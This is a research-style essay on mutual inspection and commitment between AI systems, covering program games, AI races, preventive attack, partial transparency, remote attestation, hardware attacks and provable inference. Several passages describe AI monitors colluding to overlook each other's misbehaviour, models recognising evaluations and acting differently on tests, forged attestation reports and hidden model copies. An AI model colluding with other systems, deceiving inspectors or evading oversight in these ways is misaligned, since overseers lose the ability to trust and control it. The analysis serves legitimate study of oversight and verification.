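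Longer chains of trust would be less reliable. If each system judges the next correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all the judgments in a chain of five judgments are correct only about 77% of the time. Each system's trust in the next also rests on their shared history, which is weaker evidence than a proof about the next system's code.

People may be unable to take part in mutual inspection, because they cannot show an AI system their own source code and may not be able to understand the AI system's. On one pessimistic view, twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would therefore naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. This would undermine Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that people could gain influence through coalitions.

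The same rule gives a rough idea of how much a link would help people. Suppose two AI systems and a group of people are competing for 100 units, and any two of the three can take all of it if they can trust each other. If every pair can, each party gets 33 on average. If only the two AI systems can trust each other, they get 50 each and people get nothing. If one of those systems can also exchange reliable promises with people, it gets 67, while people and the other system get about 17 each. Even one trustworthy link would help people a good deal, although the linking system would get most of the total. People would do better if some of the AI systems in the bloc already cared about them, because any compromise would then have to give weight to their interests.

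Cooperation among AI systems may be collusion from a human point of view. Two agents that set prices for rival shops are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if reading each other's programs lets them cooperate, customers pay more. If a company uses one AI system to monitor another, the monitor might agree to overlook the other's misbehavior in return for the same favor. Mutual inspection would make these bargains easier to keep, just as it would make a peace treaty easier to keep.

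### Racing against a visible rival

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams racing to build a powerful AI can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone.

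A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
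|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **µ = 4, enmity 1** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **µ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams can see each other's capabilities, two strong teams also take large risks if their capabilities are close. At an enmity of 1, the team behind would give up all its precautions to win, so the leader stays ahead only if its precautions are no larger than its lead. If it leads by 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. The last row of the table shows that seeing a rival's capability can make the race safer when enmity is lower and skill matters less.

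In this model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, and this benefit outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close.

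The Cold War illustrates how knowing a rival's capabilities can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly in response. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable inspection could have prevented some of that race. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to catch up. These cases show how the model's effects could arise, but they are too few to show which is more common.

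People in a laboratory race also responded to what their rivals did. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people racing in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers found these patterns in an exploratory analysis after the data did not support their original hypotheses. All players could see their opponents' choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding them would have made the race safer.

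Mutual inspection might also let rivals commit to precautions, which the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot do. Suppose enmity is 0.5, and both teams know that one leads by 0.25. Without an agreement, the leader takes precautions of 0.5, so it gets 0.5 on average and the other team 0.25. If both could commit to full precautions and check each other, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would double to 1 and 0.5.

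At an enmity of 1, the trailing team would gain nothing from this agreement, so the leader would have to offer it something more. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes one such offer, in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the deal can prevent a race only for some gaps between the countries, so they would need to know their relative positions to tell whether it could work.

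### Knowing when to strike

A country or AI system that expects to lose the race may consider attacking before its rival finishes. Inspection could cause such a preventive war by removing a doubt that had kept the peace. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 100 that will be divided next year, and B's AI project has a one-in-four chance of success. If the project fails, A will get 60. If it succeeds, B will be strong enough to reduce A's share to 30. Attacking now is worth 50 to A, while waiting is worth 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5, so A waits.

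If A could inspect the project and see that it would succeed, A would attack. Inspection therefore creates a one-in-four chance of war where there was none. A still prefers to inspect, because inspecting raises its average payoff to 57.5. B gets 30 instead of 70 whenever A attacks, so B would want to keep the project secret unless it could bind itself to leave A's share alone.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers three scenarios for a preventive attack and finds that the probability of war is low. According to the paper, an attack is more likely if a country is trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to stop a rival from getting one. Inspection could also help a country preserve its monopoly, by showing it how close its rivals were to catching up.

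Some reasons for expecting peace depend on governments knowing little about one another's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI probably would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But inspection could reveal that a rival's AI systems were improving themselves at great speed, and Rendall and colleagues think governments might then become willing to risk nuclear war.

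Other reasons for expecting peace would still hold if AI systems could inspect each other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that even an early superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming nuclear deterrence, since governments can disconnect their weapons' control systems from outside networks. A country confident in its deterrent would have less reason to fear a rival's lead in AI.

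Inspection might also reassure rivals about a leader's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* observes that other countries may doubt that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. Inspection that removed only the first two doubts would give them more reason to attack. Evidence of peaceful intentions would help, but rivals may worry that a government's aims will change as it becomes more powerful or its leaders change. An AI system with a readable and binding policy could be more reassuring, provided its owner could not replace the system.

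AI systems might also attack one another directly. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AGI disempowers the second if it can prepare an attack before the second has caught up and prepared a defense. Suppose the second is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defense, while the first needs 30 days to prepare an attack. The second is then safe after 18 days, and both survive. If the first read the second's code and found a flaw that cut the attack time to 12 days, only the first would survive. Inspecting the attacker might help the second system prepare its defense faster, but even instant preparation would be too late, because the attack would be ready in 12 days and the second system is 15 days behind.

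Clifton warns that the means of making war may arrive before the means of avoiding it, and this applies to inspection too. An inspector can learn a lot about a rival's strength by giving it difficult tasks, but checking whether it will keep its promises requires understanding it much more deeply. AI systems could therefore learn who is ahead, and when to attack, before they can make treaties that hold.

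## How much transparency changes the outcome

Inspection between AI systems is likely to be partial, although most of these arguments assume it is either complete or absent. Duclaux and colleagues have extended the theory of program games to partial inspection, and economists have studied since the 1990s what happens to a commitment that the other side sees imperfectly. Their results suggest that a partial view can be almost as useful as a full one or no use at all, depending largely on whether an agent can misbehave without looking any different.

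### Acting on a belief about the other program

In an ordinary program game, each program receives the other's code. In the model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program instead receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. This belief can depend on what the other player submitted. It puts 100% on the right program under full transparency, and is the same whatever the other player submitted if there is no transparency.

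Each program then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose A's program would cooperate with a copy of itself and with a program that always cooperates, but not with one that always defects. If it assigns these candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the total for the first two is 0.85. A's program therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

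This rule makes programs exploitable. A proof-based program that can read its opponent's code never cooperates with a defector. If it instead acts on a belief like the one above and the opponent is the defector, it cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

Partial transparency adds no new pure-equilibrium outcomes if both players can change what they do without changing what the other observes. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move the player might want, there is a substitute program that makes that move and looks the same to the other player. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria (those in which neither player chooses its program at random) produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game's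 pure equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

For the proof, suppose A and B have submitted programs that cooperate with each other. A could switch to a program that looks the same to B but defects. B's program would receive the same belief and still cooperate, so A would gain, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome in which either player would have preferred a different move given the other's move. The ordinary equilibria survive because players can submit programs that ignore their beliefs and make a fixed move.

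A rough calculation shows how accurate inspection must be to sustain cooperation. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets −1. Suppose each program cooperates unless the other looks like a defector. A real defector looks like one with probability *d*, and an honest program is mistaken for one with probability *f*. Two honest programs then average 2(1 − *f*) each, while a player who switches to always defecting averages 3(1 − *d*). If *d* and *f* are equal, inspection reveals nothing and switching gives a higher average payoff, as in the theorem. But if readings of both kinds of program are right 90% of the time, honest programs average 1.8 and a defector only 0.3. Cooperation is stable against this switch as long as the readings are right at least 60% of the time.

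Even an imprecise view of a program can support cooperation, provided that programs that misbehave tend to look different. Black-box testing may not meet this condition. If B can only watch A's program respond to test inputs, A can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing then deters cheating only if the program cannot tell the real encounter from a test. They connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognize when they are being tested. More tests would not help against a model that always recognized them. Hardware evidence could prevent a different kind of cheating, in which an owner secretly replaces the program after the inspection.

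### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues tested how cooperation changes between no transparency and full transparency. They used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and eight short programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, four simulate the opponent against simple programs and react to the result, and two search for proofs about what the opponent will do.

The researchers used two kinds of signal to limit what each program knew about its opponent. Behavioral signals spread the program's belief about its opponent over programs that make similar moves against the others in the set, while syntactic signals spread it over programs with similarly structured code. The researchers measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information,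 so a transparency of 0.5 means the signal supplies 1.5 bits on average.

They raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at nine levels of caution. At each point they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
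|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The outcome changes abruptly as transparency rises. At a caution of 0.8 with behavioral signals, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at all levels of transparency, but no population ended there once full cooperation was also an equilibrium. Below the transparency thresholds for full cooperation, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time.

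These thresholds probably depend on the caution rule as much as on the information. At any transparency above zero, a program's belief assigns the highest probability to its actual opponent, because every other program is at some distance from that opponent. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would therefore always be right, even at a transparency of 0.01. The programs in the experiment cannot do this, because they only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution. The theorem on undetectable deviations explains the result only at zero transparency, because above that all eight programs produce different beliefs and an opponent could in principle detect any switch.

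The results also depend on which programs the researchers chose. With full transparency, every simulated population of the eight programs reached full cooperation. When the researchers added two programs that each defect against one particular proof-searching program, 97.5% of populations did. The programs are all tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

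The outcomes of two of the pairings depend on whether one program can prove, within its length limit, something that is true only because the other program's search fails. Nobody knows how long such proofs have to be, so the thresholds above assume that they are too long to find. If they are short enough, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution there is no single threshold, because cooperation also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns.

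Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in collusion between AI systems that are meant to check each other. If sharp thresholds exist among real systems, a small increase in what these systems know about each other could make oversight fail.

### Commitments seen through noise

In a program game, both players are bound before either learns anything about the other. A different problem arises when one side commits first and the other is free to decide how to respond. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of making it. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs:

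| | B gives way | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | A gets 5, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 1 |
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 6, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If A and B move at the same time, A does better by staying flexible, whatever B does, so B resists and each gets 4. If A moves first and B sees the move, A holds firm. B then gives way, because that gets it 2 rather than 1, and A gets 5.

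Now suppose B receives a report of A's move that is right 99% of the time. If B is sure that A will hold firm, it gives way even after a report that A was flexible, because it assumes the report is wrong. But then A can be flexible and get 6. In the only stable pair of fixed strategies, A stays flexible, B resists regardless of the report, and each gets 4.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If A and B can randomize, there is another equilibrium in which A holds firm 99% of the time. B always gives way after a report that A is firm, and about half the time after a report that A is flexible. A's occasional flexibility gives B a reason to pay attention to the reports. A's average payoff is 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. It would be about 4.88 if the reports were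 right 90% of the time, and 4.5 if they were right 75% of the time. The equilibrium disappears if the reports are right only 50–75% of the time.

Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players choose between equilibria, and it selects the one close to full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reached a related result for games with more players. In almost all such games, rational players with slightly noisy observation can still reach an outcome close to at least one they could reach with perfect observation.

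In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two predictions on students playing a similar game. Each condition had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. When 1% of the signals were wrong, 13 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last. When 10% were wrong, 7 committed in the first round and 14 in the last. Noise discouraged commitment at first but, contrary to what Bagwell's result would suggest, did not destroy its value.

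Mathematical models of learning are less encouraging. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several ways players might adapt over time. Only one always led to commitment. Play typically settled on the outcome without commitment, even when there was almost no noise. AI agents that learn by trial and error might behave more like the players in these models than like Huck and Müller's students.

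The kind of error may matter more than the error rate. Bagwell's argument assumes that any report can follow any move, a condition set out in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026). Suppose instead that an inspection never wrongly reports that A is flexible, but detects flexibility only half the time. B can then safely resist whenever it receives that report. If A is flexible, it gets 6 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 5, which is no better than holding firm. The inspection therefore supports a full commitment without randomizing, despite its high error rate. An instruction to cheat found in an AI system's code might be conclusive in this way, but a suspicious answer to a test question usually would not be.

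Even accurate inspection may lose its value if it uses resources. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including common models of competing firms, a small deduction from the follower's payoff for observing the leader's move leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to accept the deduction to check. Randomizing can sometimes solve this problem too. In the example above, if looking reduces B's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which A holds firm 90% of the time, B looks half the time and otherwise gives way, and A averages 5. Alice's occasional simulations of Bobble's AI worked in much the same way.

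Bagwell's problem arises because B is free to ignore the report. In the earlier calculation with two programs, each side had committed in advance to respond to what it saw, and readings that were right 60% of the time were enough. AI systems that can commit to acting on an inspection's results may therefore need much less accurate inspections than systems that decide afterward.

### Rare clear views and constant blurred ones

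The same amount of information can have different effects depending on how it arrives. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied populations in which agents' preferences can differ from the payoffs that determine which agents multiply. They found that some equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden can break down if agents see each other's preferences perfectly, even very rarely.

Cooperation could spread even if transparency is rare. Suppose a hare is worth 1 to the hunter who catches it, a stag caught together is worth 2 to each hunter, and hunting a stag alone yields nothing. Everyone hunts hares until a few newcomers arrive who hunt stags only when each partner can clearly see that the other is also a newcomer. The newcomers earn 2 in those cases and 1 the rest of the time, while everyone else always earns 1, so the newcomers spread.

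An unreliable signal doesn't give newcomers this advantage. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any player who switches moves alone does worse, remains stable however often the signal arrives. Suppose 1% of hunters are newcomers and the signal is right 60% of the time. Only about 1.5% of the partners who look like newcomers really are, so hunting a stag with one of them would probably fail. For AI systems, occasional thorough inspections might therefore change behavior more than constant superficial monitoring.

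In many situations, knowing for certain which of two broad classes an AI system belongs to could be almost as useful as knowing its exact strategy. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) examined randomly generated games in which the second player could tell only which group the first player's strategy belonged to. With two groups instead of one, the first player gained most of the value of full commitment.

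### Language models with visible strategies

Experiments with language models have mostly studied full visibility. In repeated games run by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, models wrote scripts that could read the opposing script during play. The scripts relied on this most in the first of the ten rounds and much less later on, when they increasingly reacted to the history of play instead. The models were still responding to their opponents, since only 9.9% of the later scripts were unrelated to what the opponent had submitted before. Reading code may therefore be most valuable when two agents first meet and have no record to judge each other by.

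*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested strategies written in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps everything. Glass wrote nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decide what the dictator's required. Each strategy played dictator against all nine, including itself, which gave 81 decisions.

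If dictators could not read the documents, they would have no reason to share. Each unit matters less the more a player already has, so on Glass's scale keeping everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, while an equal split is worth 3.43 to each player. The dictator would always gain 0.68 by keeping everything and would face no retaliation. With visible documents, the strategy that always keeps everything came last with 40.4 points, because only the strategy that always shares would share with it. The strategy that always shares came second to last with 48.1. The winning strategy, with 59.1, shares only with those that would share with it.

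Visibility also created new conflicts. One strategy punishes those that share with selfish players, and another punishes those that would take from a generous player. These two took everything from each other and from several other cooperative strategies. Of the 49 decisions involving only conditional strategies, seven were to take, and these two strategies made all seven. Agents that can see how others treat third parties may disagree about who deserves cooperation, even if they would all rather cooperate than fight.

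Visible strategies help only if others interpret them correctly. Two other language models' classifications matched the final decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, and the disagreements all involved borderline classifications. But a strategy that another player wrongly judges to be selfish loses 3.43, about five times what it gains by taking instead of sharing once. Glass also describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyze the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Language models have made this kind of reading much easier, at least for short documents and scripts.

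In both experiments, players could not secretly replace the document or script they had shown, so the hidden changes described in the theorem on undetectable deviations could not occur. AI systems outside an experiment would have to rule out such changes themselves.

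## Proving that the inspected program is the one running

The rules of a program game guarantee that the program each player reads is the one that plays, but AI systems outside a game have no such guarantee. A system could give its rival a false copy of its code and weights. It could also hand over a true copy while other versions of itself, perhaps more capable ones, ran elsewhere, or it could change after the inspection. Sceptics think these tricks would be so easy and so tempting that serious rivals could never rely on inspection.

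A reader asked Clifton's co-authors how anyone would verify that they had received a true copy rather than a fake. They replied that the question was important, and that ignoring the practical difficulties makes the case for optimism look stronger than it is. They knew of plenty of work on agents that read each other's code, but none that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's actual code. They had assumed that AGIs might solve such problems in ways people can't foresee, but conceded that AGIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other. Another reader suggested letting B read A's weights directly on the machine A was communicating from. Even then, B might have to track every other copy of A, including offline copies set to start on a certain date.

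George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, made a similar objection in a 2023 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that superintelligent systems would have reason to lie to one another, and that sharing source code would expose them to attack. A listener who agreed with Hotz imagined one AI system claiming to be the same model as another and offering to answer questions about its weights. Correct answers would prove little, because a system running a different program could look them up in a copy of those weights.

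### How remote attestation works

Engineers already have a partial answer for ordinary software. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that organizations quite often claim to run one program while people suspect them of running another. Remote attestation lets a distant party check such a claim. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. *EnclaveX* (2026) and *C8s* (2026) describe how it works on current AI hardware. If A runs its program in such an environment and B wants to check it, the process is roughly this:

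| What happens | What B has to trust |
|---|---|
| As A's machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint. | The fingerprint covers everything that affects A's behavior |
| B sends a random number that it has never used before, so that A cannot reply with an old report. | B's own source of random numbers |
| The chip puts the fingerprint and the random number in a report and signs it with a secret attestation key. | Nobody has extracted the key |
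| B checks that an identity key built into the chip vouches for the attestation key, and that the manufacturer vouches for the identity key. | The manufacturer has not vouched for a fake chip or left a back door in a real one |
| B compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected. | B understood the program it inspected |

A never learns the attestation key, so it cannot write a false report even if it is much more intelligent than B. A phone similarly keeps its keys in a separate chip that the rest of the phone cannot read.

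The fingerprint describes the software at launch. If that software can later load different weights or rewrite itself, the report doesn't cover what runs afterward. B therefore has to check that the program it inspected contains no instruction allowing such changes, and that the program verifies the weights it loads.

A genuine program can also act on false inputs. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can prove that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. Suppose A's program is written to keep the peace unless B attacks. A's owner could leave the program untouched and feed it fake sensor readings that show an attack.

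AI systems can run in the protected environment used for attestation with little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same eight-chip machine with and without this protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering prompts. Training on all eight chips lost 10–13%, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent each other. Software that nobody had adapted to the protection lost 30–40%. These figures don't include the time needed to produce and check attestation reports.

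### What physical attacks have shown

Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its effect on speed. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as described and leaves physical attacks out of scope. Physical attacks have proved easier than many users of attestation had hoped.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, it works against protected environments from both Intel and AMD. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers had obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. The keys let them run AI workloads without protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks. Two similar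 attacks had appeared in the preceding weeks.

These attacks are a bigger problem for mutual inspection than for most cloud computing. A company that rents cloud computers may worry mainly about hackers and other customers, and may trust the provider's staff not to tamper with the machines. But when B inspects A, the machine usually belongs to A's owner, who can open it in private and has the strongest reason to forge a report.

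The more B stands to lose from a forged report, the more reliable attestation has to be. Suppose B cooperates with any program that presents a valid report, and A has probability *s* of having forged its report and defecting. With the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, B gets 2 from an honest partner and −1 from a forger, for an average of 2(1 − *s*) − *s*, or 2 − 3*s*. This is better than the 0 B gets from refusing to deal as long as *s* is below two thirds. If B's payoff from a betrayal were −100 instead, B should cooperate only if *s* is below about 2%. Rivals could therefore use imperfect attestation for routine trade long before they could safely use it for disarmament.

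The two sides could reduce the risk by putting the machines in a place they can both watch. Another proposal is for B to check the hardware by timing it, which doesn't require the manufacturer's keys. B writes a program that takes 10 seconds to unpack itself on a particular chip and would take at least 20 seconds on any known simulation of that chip. The program generates a secret and uses it to set up an encrypted connection. If A completes the connection after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran on the real chip. But B needs to know the chip in great detail, and A may have a faster simulation than B thinks possible or a specially made chip with a back door.

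### Weaknesses in the cryptography behind signatures

The chip signs its report with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The report can be trusted only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Someone who calculated a manufacturer's private key could vouch for chips that do not exist, without touching a real one.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and said they are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics designed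 to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the signatures used in attestation are affected.

Three days earlier, US agencies had published their own warning. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the accompanying guidance told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software. The guidance did not state that anyone had broken those methods. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list of methods that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Neither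 company has confirmed this.

If signatures need replacing, software can switch quickly, but a key built into a chip may last as long as the chip. The National Security Agency warned that buyers who neglect quantum-resistant protection now may later face costly hardware replacement. If AI systems attest to each other and one discovers a weakness in the signatures before its rivals do, it could forge reports that they would accept, so the most capable system's signature might be the least reliable.

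### Proving that a particular model produced an output

A's owner can also prove which model produced each output, without asking B to trust a chip. The owner first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment. For each output, the owner produces a cryptographic proof that the committed model computed it from a given input. If B has inspected the committed weights, or trusts someone who has, the owner cannot secretly substitute another model for any output it proves. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

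Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced such a system, FlashProve. Anthropic suggests that FlashProve, besides its commercial uses, could help verify compliance with rules that limit the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system and compares it with FlashProve. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead. The table counts text in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce one at a time.

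| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest model tested** | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion parameters each | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| **Time compared with running the model** | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| **Size of a proof** | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per request |
| **Hides the weights** | No | Yes |
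| **What one proof covers** | A whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | By default, one token |

Running a model at 50 times the normal effort would be impractical for everyday use, but two AI systems negotiating over something valuable could easily afford to prove every important message, at least for models the size of Qwen2.5-32B. Sable proves 4,096 tokens from that model in 92.5 seconds on a single chip. Solberg estimates that proving a request of this length costs 6.4 cents, and one processor core can check the proof in about 19 seconds.

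Both systems have limits that a rival could exploit. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the computation, so a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that hides the weights afresh in every proof and has no such limit. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling. If A cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply, so A could drop a condition from the end of a promise.

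The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. Ordinary AI computation rounds numbers in ways that vary with the hardware and the order of operations. A cryptographic proof needs every step to be exact, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. With Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. B would have to inspect the converted version, because a model that behaves safely before conversion could occasionally produce different tokens afterward.

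Sable and FlashProve have an advantage over attestation because they rely on hash functions, the tools that produce fingerprints, instead of signatures. Their proofs are unaffected if Valsorda is right about which methods are weak. Anthropic's team and its collaborators proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they have only tested the software that runs it, not proved it secure.

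Proofs can require less computation if the parties accept less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the server commits to every intermediate value in a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof in an older system called zkLLM. But B sees only a small part of the computation, so A could change another part without being detected unless B checks many paths.

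Even a perfect proof that the inspected model produced an output doesn't constrain what A's owner does with that output. If A's model writes that it will not attack, the owner could still order an attack through another system.

### Running the computation again

B could instead ask a trusted party to repeat some of A's computations and compare the results. But the results often differ even when A is honest. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always picked the most probable token. Tiny rounding differences can change one token, and every later token depends on that one.

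*DiFR* proposes ways to tell whether an output differs from a trusted rerun by more than this noise could explain. A's owner might also remove the noise by keeping the software and settings constant. Researchers have shown that outputs then become exactly repeatable, and have predicted the exact outputs of several generations of NVIDIA chips by simulating them on an ordinary processor. Thinking Machines, an AI company that uses repeatable computation in training, reported a slowdown of about 5%.

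Checking every output this way would double the work, so *DiFR* recommends checking a random sample. This works against persistent cheating. If B's checker repeats 1% of A's outputs and A has used a different model for 500 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If A uses a different model only once, for the message that matters most, the chance is 1%. Sampling could help a customer who suspects a company of serving a cheaper model, but it offers little protection against a rival that plans to cheat once. To guard against such a rival, B needs to check the decisive output before acting on it.

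The checker also needs A's weights. A may not want to give them to B, so the two sides would have to agree on a third party to hold them, or on a sealed machine that runs the comparison and reports only the result. The sealed machine would also need attestation.

### Looking for copies elsewhere

Attestation and proofs show what happened on one machine or how one output was produced, so they cannot rule out that A has another copy in a hidden data center. To check for one, B needs to know where A's hardware is and what it is doing. Researchers have studied this problem mainly for treaties between countries.

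*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyzes ways to enforce such treaties by tracking AI chips. Under one approach, the parties agree on a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, then verify everything above it. This works better for limiting training than for finding copies. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, so a threshold low enough to catch a hidden copy would require tracking a great many small computers. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and does not assess legal, commercial or political obstacles.

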